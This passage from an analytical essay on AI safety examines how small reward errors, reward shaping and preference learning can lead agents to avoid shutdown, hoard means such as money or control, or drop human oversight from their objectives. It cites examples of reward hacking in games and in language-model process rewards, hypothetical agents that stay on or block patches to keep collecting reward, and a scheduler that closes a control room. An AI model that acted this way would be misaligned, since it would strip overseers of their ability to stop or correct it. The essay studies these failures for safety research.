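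Pokou's condition can be too strict because it is stated in terms of total values. Suppose the agent can delay shutting down by one step, which would lower its total reward by about 1, with gamma at 0.99 and e at 0.1. Errors of 0.1 per step can shift total values by as much as 10, so the theorem guarantees the choice only if the gap is above 20. The agent will still shut down immediately, because it will be off from the next step onwards in either case, so the later rewards and their errors cancel. The two choices differ only in the first step, where the errors add up to at most 0.2, less than the gap of about 1.

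### States that only resemble shutdown

The margin in favor of shutting down has to hold against every alternative, including some that hardly look like staying on. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, asked whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will still do so in a slightly different one. They assume that in the first environment, every policy within some distance epsilon of optimal shuts down after at most N steps on average. Any policy that takes longer must therefore lose at least epsilon in some state, which is a form of margin. They proved that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within epsilon/2 of optimal shuts down after at most N + 1 steps on average, provided that no other state is too much like shutdown.

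Their counterexample shows why the proviso matters. Shutdown gives no reward, and in the altered environment every action that used to lead to shutdown leads to a hibernation state instead. At each step in hibernation, the agent can get a tiny reward and has an equally tiny chance of returning to states where it can get more. If that chance is one in a thousand, the agent will stay there for about a thousand steps on average. The two environments are almost the same by Gunter and colleagues' distance measure, yet no nearly optimal policy in the new one ever shuts down. They call this "playing dead", after digital organisms that did something similar in simulated evolution experiments.

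The margin between shutdown and a state that differs from it in only one respect is close to zero, even when the margin between shutdown and ordinary work is large. Gunter and colleagues add that their theorem may hold only for extremely small changes in practice, and that an agent that eventually shuts down may resist for a while first.

### How often random errors change the choice

Errors larger than half the margin can change the choice but need not. To see how often they do, suppose that shutdown competes with k ways of staying on, each a state in which the agent can remain. The intended reward gives shutdown a margin of m over every one of them. Each of the k + 1 rewards then receives an independent error, which is equally likely to take any value between −e and +e, and the reward for shutdown recurs at each step. If m is no more than 2e, shutdown stays optimal with probability

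a + (1 − a^(k+1)) / (k + 1), where a = m / 2e

| Margin of shutdown | k = 1 | k = 9 | k = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5e | 72% | 35% | 26% |
| e | 88% | 60% | 51% |
| 1.5e | 97% | 84% | 76% |
| 2e | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The formula has two parts because shutdown can win in two ways. If we count the intended reward of staying on as 0, the reward after error is at most e for every way of staying on, and between m − e and m + e for shutdown. With probability a, shutdown's reward is above e, so it wins automatically. Otherwise, its reward is in the range that the k ways of staying on can also reach, and it has to beat all of them.

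In the top row, the size of the errors does not affect how often shutdown is optimal. If shutdown and 99 other options all have exactly the same intended reward, shutdown is optimal 1% of the time whether the errors are a billionth or 10.

The global theorem also applies in this row, because tied states satisfy Turner and Tadepalli's closure condition. If a set of errors makes shutdown best, swapping shutdown's error with that of any of the k ways of staying on gives an equally likely set of errors that makes that way best. Staying on is therefore best k times as often as shutdown.

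With a positive margin, the swap works only when shutdown's reward falls within the range that the others can reach, which happens less often as the margin grows. The counting argument therefore weakens gradually. For k = 99, the odds in favour of staying on fall from 99:1 at a tie to about even at a margin of e, and at 2e staying on cannot beat shutdown.

Adding more ways of staying on has a limited effect on the chance of shutdown. At a margin of e, going from 9 ways to 99 lowers that chance from 60% to 51%, and no number of options can lower it below 50%. The largest of 99 random errors is almost certainly close to +e already, so more options change little. The floor exists because the errors have a maximum size. If they followed a bell curve, no margin would be completely safe, but the margin needed for a given chance of shutdown would grow slowly with the number of options. The largest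 of 99 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of a million about 4.9.

The number k counts independent errors, and there may be far fewer of these than there are options. Suppose a robot's goal contains one mistake, a slight liking for being switched on. This adds the same amount to the value of every way of staying on, so with 99 such ways and a margin of e, shutdown is optimal 88% of the time, the same as for k = 1. In Thorstad's example of the old lady, how much the number of crimes mattered also depended on whether the errors were independent.

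Whether errors are independent also matters for Thorstad's Dreamland. If the options are tied and there are 99 ways of staying on, adding 99 sheep-counting states with independent errors would raise the chance of a harmless outcome from 1% to 50%. If the agent values all of these states alike, they share one error and the chance falls back to about 1%.

In the fork with Thorstad's rewards, allowing an error of up to 1 in every state makes the margin equal to e. The only serious competitors to shutdown are L1 and the alternation between L1 and L2, because R1 and R2 are 2 below shutdown. Shutdown stays optimal in about 85% of cases. It stayed optimal in only 43% of the permutations within the same tolerance, because the rewards are whole numbers and such a permutation changes each one by exactly 1 or not at all.

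### Goals that many plans fully satisfy

This matters because ties are common in the goals people state. People usually say what they want done and have no opinion about the rest. In the dissertation, Turner notes that when rewards come from a continuous probability distribution, the chance that two different courses of action are both exactly optimal is zero, but people don't choose their goals at random.

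The tie is explicit in older work on planning, where researchers generally treat all plans that satisfy the goal as equally good, according to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey of planning under uncertainty. One of the survey's examples is an office robot that delivers mail. It receives a reward of 10 in every state where no mail is waiting and it is carrying none, and 0 in every other state, and its actions carry no penalty.

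Suppose the robot has delivered the last letter of the day and gets a reward of 10 per step whether it switches itself off, waits beside the charger or wanders round the building all night. With gamma at 0.99, each option is worth 1,000. In general, if a goal gives a fixed reward per step whenever some condition holds, every course of action that keeps the condition true has the same total, and if shutdown is one of them, its margin over the others is zero. A preference of 0.001 for a warm corridor is then enough to keep the robot on. If there are 99 places where it could spend the night, and the near-miss goal has a tiny independent error for each option, including shutdown, the robot switches itself off 1% of the time.

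Designers who notice such a tie can break it with a small bonus for being off. If they trust their rewards to within 0.1, a bonus of 0.3 per step is enough, because it exceeds the 2e threshold of 0.2. The robot would still deliver its letter before switching off, since switching off first would earn it 0.3 per step instead of the 10.3 it could earn after delivery. Such ties are hard to notice, because a goal that doesn't specify what happens after the task is done looks complete to the person who wrote it.

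Asking the robot to maximise the probability that the mail has been delivered breaks the tie, but in the wrong direction. According to the survey, when an agent cannot fully observe its situation, the plan with the highest probability of success may be infinitely long.

Suppose the robot is 99% sure that it put the last letter in the right tray, and each check has a 90% chance of finding and correcting a mistake if there is one. The chance of failure falls from 1% to 0.1%, then to 0.01%, and never reaches zero. A robot that maximises the probability of success will go on checking forever, because each check raises that probability.

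The survey also describes an alternative in which the agent may follow any plan whose probability of success exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 99.5%, the robot has done enough after one check. But checking once and then switching off is now exactly as acceptable as checking a thousand times, so the two plans are tied again.

Shutting down is strictly better than staying on only if staying on carries a penalty. Suppose delivery is worth 10 and each check carries a penalty of 0.001. Before the penalty, the first three checks are worth 0.09, 0.009 and 0.0009, so the robot checks twice and stops. The advantage of stopping over checking again is never more than 0.001, a ten-thousandth of the value of the delivery. If the near-miss goal omits the penalty, the robot never stops.

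### The horizon

In the calculations so far, as in Turner and colleagues' model, the agent earns a reward at every step that it is shut down. Other researchers, such as Krakovna and Kramar (2023) in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give the reward for shutdown only once. The size of the error needed to change the optimal choice differs greatly between the two models.

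Suppose shutdown pays 1 once and nothing afterwards, and staying on should pay nothing. An error gives the agent d at every step that it stays on, for a total of d/(1 − gamma). Staying on therefore wins when

d > 1 − gamma

With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of just over 0.01 per step is enough to change the optimal choice, and at 0.9999 an error of just over 0.0001 is enough. If the agent ranks policies by average reward, a one-time reward adds nothing to the average, so any positive error per step changes the optimal choice.

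If shutdown gives a reward of 1 at every step, its total discounted reward is 1/(1 − gamma). The same factor multiplies both sides of the comparison, so staying on has the higher total only when d exceeds 1, whatever the horizon. Errors can also be of either kind, so there are four cases. The last two columns give the value d must exceed for staying on to have the higher total.

| Shutdown pays 1 | The error pays d for staying on | gamma = 0.99 | gamma = 0.9999 |
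|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | At every step | 1 | 1 |
| Once | At every step | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| At every step | Once | 100 | 10,000 |
| Once | Once | 1 | 1 |

A long horizon favors whichever option has the recurring reward. The third row of the table assumes that the agent must permanently give up shutdown to collect the extra reward, as it does in the fork. If it could collect the reward and then shut down, it would do so whenever d exceeded 1, shutting down one step late.

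Designers have reason to distrust a one-time bonus for shutting down, because they would have to enlarge it every time they lengthened the agent's horizon. For the agent to shut down despite an error of 0.1 per step, the bonus must be at least 10 at a gamma of 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.9999. A penalty for each step the agent stays on after being told to stop would not have this problem, because it recurs for as long as the error does.

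Adding the same amount to every state's reward does not change the optimal choice in the recurring model. In the one-time model, it favours staying on, because an agent that stays on collects the extra amount at every step, while an agent that shuts down collects it once. With gamma at 0.99, adding 0.02 to every state's reward raises the value of shutdown from 1 to 1.02 and the value of staying on from 0 to 2.

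Which model is right depends on what the numbers represent. The recurring model fits if they measure how good the world is at each moment, by the standard of whoever holds the goal, because the world continues after a robot is switched off. The office is still clean or dirty the next day, and the engineer is still in charge of it. An agent that cares about the office will therefore compare, step by step, the future in which it is off with the future in which it is on.

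The one-time model fits an agent that cares only about the rewards it receives while running. It also matches the usual practice in reinforcement learning, where no rewards arrive after the task ends. The two models agree when the shutdown reward is zero, since receiving zero once gives the same total as receiving it forever. Gunter and colleagues mention agents of this kind, which receive negative rewards in every state except shutdown and therefore shut down as soon as they can. They describe such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful.

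For the intended reward, the recurring model seems better to me because designers want a shutdown to last. But the agent acts on its own goal, and a system trained on tasks that end with a bonus might well have learned to value the bonus as a single event. An argument that the agent will shut down should therefore state which model it uses, because under the one-time model it holds only up to a certain horizon.

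Suppose the goal counts the seizure of control from humanity as a single loss of 100 when it happens. A bonus of 0.01 per step for green tea outweighs that loss if the seizure secures the tea for good and gamma exceeds 0.9999. If the goal instead counts a loss of 100 for every step that people spend without control, the bonus is far smaller than the loss at any gamma. Thorstad's swamping can therefore happen through duration as well as quantity, and a goal that assigns a large number to a harm can still be vulnerable to it if the harm is counted only once.

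### When the intended reward already favours staying on

If the intended reward ranks one choice above another by more than 2e, any goal within e of it ranks them the same way. So if the intended reward favours staying on over shutdown by more than 2e, no error of e or less will make the agent accept shutdown.

When the margin is below 2e, random errors tend to favour the side with more independent options, which in most environments is staying on. Suppose each of the k ways of staying on is better than shutdown by e, and the random errors are the same as before. Shutdown becomes optimal with probability (1 − a)^(k+1)/(k + 1), where a is again 1/2. That is 12.5% for k = 1, about one in ten thousand for k = 9, and practically zero for k = 99. When shutdown was better by e, errors overturned it in 12.5%, 40% and 49% of cases for the same values of k. This tendency is the part of the original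 claim that holds for near-miss goals.

This case is not unusual, since an agent must run for a while to do anything useful. *The Veto Variable* points out that if a goal requires some period of operation, an earlier shutdown by definition reduces how far the agent achieves it. This argument does not depend on any claim about what most goals have in common.

Suppose a robot has 30 steps left before it delivers a letter worth 10, and otherwise earns nothing, whether it is on or off. With gamma at 0.99, finishing the errand and then switching off is worth about 7.4 more than switching off now. If each reward is off by at most e, the errors can favour immediate shutdown by at most 2e, before discounting, at each of the 30 steps, and by nothing after that. They therefore have to reach about 0.14 per step before switching off early becomes better. Under a goal with smaller errors than that, the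 robot still does better by staying on to deliver the letter.

The designers usually also want the robot to stop when told to. Whether to stop after the instruction is a separate choice with its own margin, since the intended reward can depend on whether the instruction has arrived. If the designers wrote a reward that does not depend on the instruction, the margin of 7.4 still applies when the engineer reaches for the switch. The robot would then resist because of the reward as written, even without any error.

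When the designers do want the agent to stay on, the 2e bound also limits what it can lose through its actions while on to 2e of intended reward per step, however much power it has gathered. But e is the largest error in any state the agent could reach, and an agent with more power can reach more states. Suppose the rewards are accurate to within 0.1 in every state the designers examined, but too high by 5 in one they never considered. An agent that cannot reach that state loses at most 0.2 per step, while one that can may lose up to 5.1.

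## Objectives that reward a means as if it were an end

Designers often reward an agent for getting closer to a goal as well as for reaching it. People who judge an agent's behaviour tend to do the same, because a promising position looks better to them than a hopeless one. The resulting objective over-rewards states that are useful but not good in themselves. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, showed that such an error can be small compared with the largest reward and still make the worst available policy optimal.

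### An agent that never spends the money

Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1 and the terminal goal gives a large reward M. In the common state and at the instrumental goal, the agent can stay or move. Moving from the common state succeeds only with a small probability p, while moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal. The agent cannot stay at the terminal goal and always returns from it to the common state.

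For example, an agent might run a charity. In the common state, it is looking for a donor. At the instrumental goal, it has enough money for one clinic and pays an account fee of 1 per step. At the terminal goal, it opens the clinic, which uses up the money.

With M = 20 and p = 1/15, an agent that always moves spends, on average, 15 of every 17 steps looking for a donor, one holding the money and one opening a clinic. Its average reward per step is (20 − 1)/17, or about 1.12, the highest of any policy. Holding the money forever earns −1 per step, the lowest.

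Now suppose a near-miss goal gives x for holding the money instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. Holding the money forever earns x per step and opening clinics earns (x + 20)/17, so holding earns more when x exceeds 20/16, or 1.25. Above that value, the agent raises the money for one clinic and never opens it. The paper's illustration sets x at M/20, which is 1 here, just below that threshold. At x = 1, the agent holds the money forever only if p is below 1/19.

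The threshold of 1.25 applies to an agent that ranks policies by average reward. It rises to about 1.43 with a discount factor of 0.99 and to about 3.02 with a discount factor of 0.9, because a less patient agent gives more weight to the clinic it could open on the next step.

### Mixing reward with value

Marklund and colleagues define a systematic error, which they call conflation. An arbitrary error at the instrumental goal would be more contrived. The value of a state, V*, is the reward the agent can expect to collect from there onwards under the best policy, compared with collecting the best average reward at every step. If we set the value of the common state to 0, holding the money has a value of 16.76, since it saves an average of 15 steps of fundraising worth 1.12 each. Opening a clinic has a value of 18.88.

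A near-miss goal R conflates reward and value to degree beta if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

c × R(s) + k = (1 − beta) × R*(s) + beta × V*(s)

in every state s. The constants are there because rescaling a goal or adding a fixed amount to it changes no decision. With c = 1 and k = 0, the charity's agent gets −1 + 17.76 × beta for holding the money and 20 − 1.12 × beta for opening a clinic. Holding the money forever becomes optimal when beta exceeds about 0.126, so a mixture of 87% reward and 13% value is enough.

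Theorem 1 generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, every policy that is optimal under the conflated goal earns −1 if M is large enough and p small enough. In a longer 2025 version of the paper by Marklund and colleagues, the proof uses the conditions p < beta/3 and M > 9/beta², which are stricter than necessary. Solving the example directly gives a threshold for beta of roughly p + 1/M.

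| M | p | Best intended reward per step | Error at the instrumental goal that traps the agent | That error as a share of M | Degree of conflation that traps the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/15 | 1.12 | 2.25 | 11% | 12.6% |
| 100 | 1/100 | 0.97 | 1.99 | 2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In each version of the example, the agent behaves as intended if the degree of conflation is below some threshold. The theorem shows that no single degree is safe in all versions. This is weaker than the claim that slight conflation is usually disastrous.

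The paper also explains this geometrically, using a triangle whose corners stand for spending all one's time in the common state, at the instrumental goal or at the terminal goal. Each policy is a point in the triangle, determined by the share of time it spends at each of the three in the long run. The points the agent can reach form a much flatter triangle along the edge between the common state and the instrumental goal, because no policy spends more than 1/17 of its time at the terminal goal. A reward function is a direction, and the best policy is the reachable point furthest in that direction.

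When M is large, the intended reward points almost straight up, so the best point is the top corner of the flat triangle. The side from this corner down to the instrumental goal is almost horizontal, so tilting the reward slightly to the right makes the other end of that side the furthest point in the reward's direction. In the charity example, a tilt of 5.6 degrees is enough to move the policy from the best corner directly to the worst.

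### Why the 2e bound still holds

These results are consistent with the 2e bound, under which an agent loses at most twice the largest reward error per step. The trapped agent loses 2.12 per step, and an error of 2.25 permits a loss of up to 4.5. If the rewards of all three states can be wrong at once, in whichever direction does most damage, errors of 1.125 are enough to trap the agent. This is close to the limit set by the bound, which rules out holding the money forever when the largest error is below 1.06, half of the trapped agent's loss.

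An error of 2.25 is small compared with the reward of 20, but it exceeds the difference between the best and worst policies, which is 2.12 per step. That difference is small because the agent can collect the reward at most once every 17 steps on average. The agent can also collect the error at every step, since nothing forces it to leave the instrumental goal.

The same comparison explains the rough threshold for beta. Conflation adds about beta × M to the reward for each step at the instrumental goal, while opening clinics earns about p × M per step. If success is rare, receiving a few per cent of its value at every step yields more reward than pursuing success. Designers who state their tolerance for error as a percentage of the largest reward will therefore overestimate how safe they are. They should compare the error with the difference in average reward between the policies they want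 and the ones they fear.

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive in this way. Some states give a high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, and others have high value and are easy to occupy but give a reward well below average.

### Paying for progress

Engineers add rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent learns slowly if it gets a reward only at the end. Marklund and colleagues describe two failures. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course drove in circles, hitting the same ones again and again, and never finished the lap. A simulated cyclist rewarded for moving closer to its destination circled around it.

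Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the extra reward. In the safe form, the designer assigns each state a number, its potential, and on each move the agent receives an extra reward equal to the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. Skalse and colleagues' distance between reward functions ignores extra rewards of this form.

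Suppose the charity uses V* as the potential, without discounting. The agent gains 16.76 when it raises the money and 2.12 when it opens the clinic, then loses 18.88 when it goes back to looking for donors, so each round trip adds up to zero. Holding the money for another step doesn't change the potential, so the agent still gets −1 for that step. The agent gets the same information about which states are useful, but it is rewarded for reaching them rather than for staying in them.

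According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed during training, but many current methods revise the extra reward as the agent learns. Designers also often ignore the safe form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the reward functions it generated with language models carry no such guarantee. It adds that repeated per-step bonuses can favour delaying the end of a task, while a one-time bonus does not accumulate but can still change which course of action the agent prefers.

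### How preference learning produces the mixture

Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices instead of writing one. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

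The standard method shows a person two short clips of behaviour and asks which is better. It assumes that the person is more likely to choose the clip with the higher total reward. But people also consider what will happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of chess, where someone who cares only about winning will still prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. The paper's model of choice therefore adds the value of the clip's final state to the total reward within the clip.

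Suppose two clips start in the same state s and last one step, one ending in state a and the other in state b. The person compares

R*(s) + V*(a) with R*(s) + V*(b)

while the learning method assumes a comparison of

R(s) + R(a) with R(s) + R(b)

The first term cancels in both lines, so the learned reward must satisfy R(a) − R(b) = V*(a) − V*(b) to match the person's choices. By Theorem 2, if unlimited one-step comparisons link all the states in an environment, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is conflation to degree 1.

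In the charity example, the learned rewards are 0, 16.76 and 18.88. Under these rewards, opening clinics earns about 2.10 per step and holding the money earns 16.76. By Theorem 3, the learned goal makes the agent hold the money forever exactly when M exceeds (1 + p + p²)/(1 − p²), which is about 1.08 when p is 1/15. The person's choices contain no mistakes, since holding the money is better than looking for a donor.

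These theorems use one-step clips. Longer clips should weaken the effect, because the value of the last state is one term in a longer sum. Marklund and colleagues write that longer clips still yield some mixture and that severe misalignment follows, but they do not prove it. Whether severe misalignment follows in a given environment depends on whether the remaining mixture exceeds the threshold.

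Conflation also depends on what people's choices express. If people judge each action against the best available one, the learned quantity is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. In the charity, keeping the money for another step has an advantage of −2.12. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. According to Marklund and colleagues, using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the optimal policies, but agents did poorly in experiments where the learned reward only approximated it.

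Marklund and Van Roy propose learning a reward function and a value function from the choices, then discarding the value function. They prove that this recovers the person's goal even if the person has false beliefs about the environment. The proof assumes, among other things, that the person expects the long-run future to be the same whatever state a clip ends in. This is true of the charity, which always returns to fundraising, but not of the fork, where shutdown and the two rooms are all permanent. The guarantee may therefore fail for irreversible choices, where an error would matter most.

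### Evidence from games and language models

The paper's main empirical example comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). They trained agents on nine games with rewards learned from comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. They then froze some of the learned reward functions and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals, and their learned reward rose sharply as their game scores collapsed.

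In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, it moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues interpret the first behaviour as the result of conflating a means with an end. They treat part of the second as a separate problem, because the agent sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed, which suggests that the learned reward also favoured near misses.

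The ladder is weaker evidence for Theorem 2 than it appears. The frozen reward functions apparently came from runs in which a program that knew the game's score, not a person, compared the clips, and such a program does not consider what happens after a clip ends. The learned function may instead have rewarded the ladder because it spread credit over the moments before a success, or because the labels automatically preferred expert play. Either would still reward a means, but through a different mechanism. Theorem 2 better fits the finding that human annotators favoured clips in which the agent explored in promising directions. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour.

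Similar problems arise when developers reward language models for their intermediate reasoning. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the average step score and 60% to the final verdict. The models learned to split simple operations into needless sub-steps, which raised the proportion of correct steps. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that under two methods of scoring steps, reward rose rapidly while the output grew repetitive and accuracy fell. A reward that tied each step to the final outcome avoided this.

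A language model can also pursue a means that no longer serves its goal. In a test from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a grid world had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to its goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key still influenced the agent's behaviour. The agent could have learned an attraction to keys, or it could have failed to work out that the key no longer mattered.

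Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first and then for longer. If the learned reward function rewards each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the system earns the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

### When the means is money, control or staying on

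None of these agents seeks power in the ordinary sense. The ladder gives the agent that climbs it no control over anyone. Even in the charity example, all three states have the same power over a long horizon by Turner and colleagues' definition, because the agent can get from any of them to any other.

Hoarding amounts to power-seeking when the means is useful for many purposes and the agent can keep or accumulate it. Money is the clearest example. If the charity's account could hold enough for ten clinics, a conflated goal would value each additional sum too, so the agent would get more reward per step as the balance grew. The same would be true of control over computers or people. The power-seeking theorems concern agents that gather resources to help them collect reward and would spend them at the right moment, whereas an agent with a conflated goal has no reason to spend them.

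Conflating means with ends partly answers the random-goals objection, because it raises the reward of useful states in particular rather than rearranging the intended reward at random. Careful training on accurate human judgements can therefore produce it. But it only raises the reward of states that are useful for the designers' own purpose, and those states may not give power.

Rewarding continued operation is the case closest to the shutdown problem. Suppose people compare clips of the mail robot and prefer those where it is running to those where it has stopped halfway, because a running robot will deliver the letter. A method that treats these preferences as comparisons of the reward within each clip gives the robot a bonus for running. After the last delivery, staying on and shutting off are otherwise equally good, so any bonus for running, however small, keeps the robot on.

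Marklund and colleagues discuss shutdown only briefly, and with a different example. If the designers' final goal is for the agent to shut down, steps towards shutdown have value as means. A goal that conflates means with ends rewards those steps in themselves, so the agent may stay on to keep collecting the reward. Marklund and colleagues distinguish this from the usual mechanism, in which an agent stays on because its other goals require it.

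Whether the mechanism works depends on how the objective rewards shutdown. Suppose shutdown gives a one-time reward of 10, gamma is 0.99, and the robot is one step away from shutting down. Its current state is worth 9.9, and a conflated goal gives 9.9 × beta for every step the robot stays there. Waiting forever is worth 990 × beta, which is more than switching off is worth once beta exceeds about 1%.

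If shutdown instead gives more reward at every step than any other state, and the robot can stay shut down permanently, then shutdown has both the highest reward and the highest value. Any mixture of the two also ranks it first, so no degree of conflating them makes staying on better. The sensitivity to conflation arises only when the agent cannot keep collecting the reward.

Marklund and colleagues do not claim that conflation generally leads to power-seeking. Their theorems on misalignment apply only to the three-state example, and they leave a general version to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They concede that the outcomes in the games were not catastrophic. In slides for a talk on the paper, Infanger and colleagues describe the aim as finding out which conditions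 lead to catastrophe "(if at all)".

In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the same three researchers note that most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed reward are benign and that designers can usually patch the flaw. Ibarz and colleagues found the same in their games. The exploitation persisted only when they froze the reward, because otherwise annotators could mark down the new behaviour as it appeared. Patching works only if people can still change the agent's goal. An agent rewarded at every step for keeping control would lose that reward if the flaw were patched, so it has a reason to prevent the patch.

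## Objectives that leave something out

The charity's objective gave too much reward to something useful. Designers can also give no reward to something they care about, because they can't measure it or never thought of it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out when such an omission ruins the outcome. Their argument does not rely on counting goals, so the random-goals objection does not apply to it.

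### A shared budget

In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. More of each is better, but a shared resource limit keeps them from all being high at once, and each has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on fewer than L of the attributes. The robot then moves the world towards the possible state with the highest proxy score.

Theorem 1 states that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

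This may do little harm if the omitted attributes matter little. Theorem 2 identifies when the harm has no limit. Its condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that respect the resource limit and give the person at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. The condition holds if and only if, for every such proxy and every u, optimisation ends at u or below once the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The result does not depend on the path the robot takes or on which attributes the person chose to include.

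Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the robot raises each to about 7.1 and cuts the other two to zero, which gives a utility of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, utility rises at first and then drops below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

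But the designers' loss stops at 29% of the best total, however far the robot optimises. The paper presents the example as a case of Theorem 2, yet with squared costs a negative value uses up resources just as a positive one does, so the robot gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero.

### One attribute in a hundred

Suppose a designer cares equally about 100 attributes and has 100 units of resources to divide among them. The best division gives each attribute one unit. The agent's proxy objective includes 99 of the attributes and values each exactly as the designer does, so the agent takes the omitted attribute's unit and spreads it over the others.

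In one version of the example, x units of an attribute are worth the square root of x. The best total is then 100, and optimizing the proxy gives 99 × √(100/99), or about 99.5. In the other version, x units are worth the natural logarithm of x. The best total is 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. As the agent moves the omitted attribute's unit to the other 99, they gain about 1 in total, while the omitted attribute's value falls without limit as its share approaches zero.

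| Share of the omitted attribute's unit that the agent takes | Total, square-root version | Total, logarithmic version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 99.96 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 99.77 | −1.41 |
| 99% | 99.59 | −3.62 |
| 99.9999% | 99.50 | −12.82 |
| All | 99.50 | No lower limit |

The logarithmic total falls slowly, by about 2.3 for each further tenfold cut in the omitted attribute. Cutting that attribute from one unit to a millionth of a unit does as much harm as cutting all 100 attributes by 12%. A floor well above zero on the omitted attribute would therefore limit the damage even in this version.

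When utility is a sum of separate parts, as it is here, a simple rule limits the loss:

loss ≤ worth of the omitted attribute in the best state − its worth at its floor

The rule holds because the proxy is correct about everything except what it omits, so the state the agent chooses is at least as good as the best state when the omitted part is ignored. In the square-root version, the loss can be at most 1 − 0 = 1, and it is actually 0.5. In the logarithmic version, the loss has no limit.

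The damage from omitting attributes depends less on how many are omitted than on whether any of them is essential, meaning that no possible amount of the others can make up for losing it. In the square-root version, a proxy that omits half of the attributes still leads to a total of 70.7. In the logarithmic version, the loss from a single omission can outweigh any gain elsewhere.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that Theorem 2 does not capture this well because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and an omission can do serious harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The logarithmic version shows why he is right. Multiplying the 100 attributes together ranks states in the same order as adding their logarithms, but the product can never fall below 0. The theorem therefore does not apply to the product, even though an agent that optimises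 the same proxy takes it from 1 to 0, its worst possible value.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. When it holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the logarithmic version, the condition holds whenever the omitted attribute starts above zero. In the square-root version, it holds only if today's total exceeds 99.5. Starting from a total of 80, optimising the faulty proxy would be a great improvement.

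### Why a wrong objective should be worse than slightly bad

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the AXRP interview, Turner said that the law explains why an agent with a proxy goal does somewhat badly, but not why it does so badly that everyone dies. He asked, "why isn't it just a little bit bad?" and regarded power-seeking as a big part of the answer.

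The square-root version supports Turner, since an agent with a faulty objective and complete control of the budget leaves the designer only half a per cent worse off. The logarithmic version shows, without any theorem about power, that Goodhart's law can lead to disaster if the omitted attribute is essential. But it assumes that the agent can redirect the entire budget. An agent that can redirect only half of the unit allocated to the omitted attribute reduces the total by just 0.19, so the harm depends on how much the agent controls. Turner's theorems are relevant to why an agent might seek that control, and the model of omitted attributes to why that control would be harmful.

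*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that Goodhart's law leads to a loss of human control if instrumental convergence, which it adds as a separate premise, also holds.

Leaving an attribute out of an objective directly reduces human power when that attribute is people's control over the system or a resource they need. Suppose an AI system schedules a factory, and its objective includes output, energy use and defects but not the engineers' ability to stop the line. Keeping that ability requires a staffed control room and slightly slower machines. The system gets a higher score by closing the control room, even though it places no value on control and would sacrifice any other omitted attribute that used resources.

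This argument requires human control to compete with something in the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that every attribute uses up resources, but an off switch might use none. The objective would then have the same value with or without the switch, and small errors would determine whether the switch exists, as with any other tie. The model also does not show that an agent would resist shutdown, because its robot always obeys an instruction to stop. It is a separate question whether a nearly aligned system would leave human control out of its goal at all.

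### Including everything and weighing it wrongly

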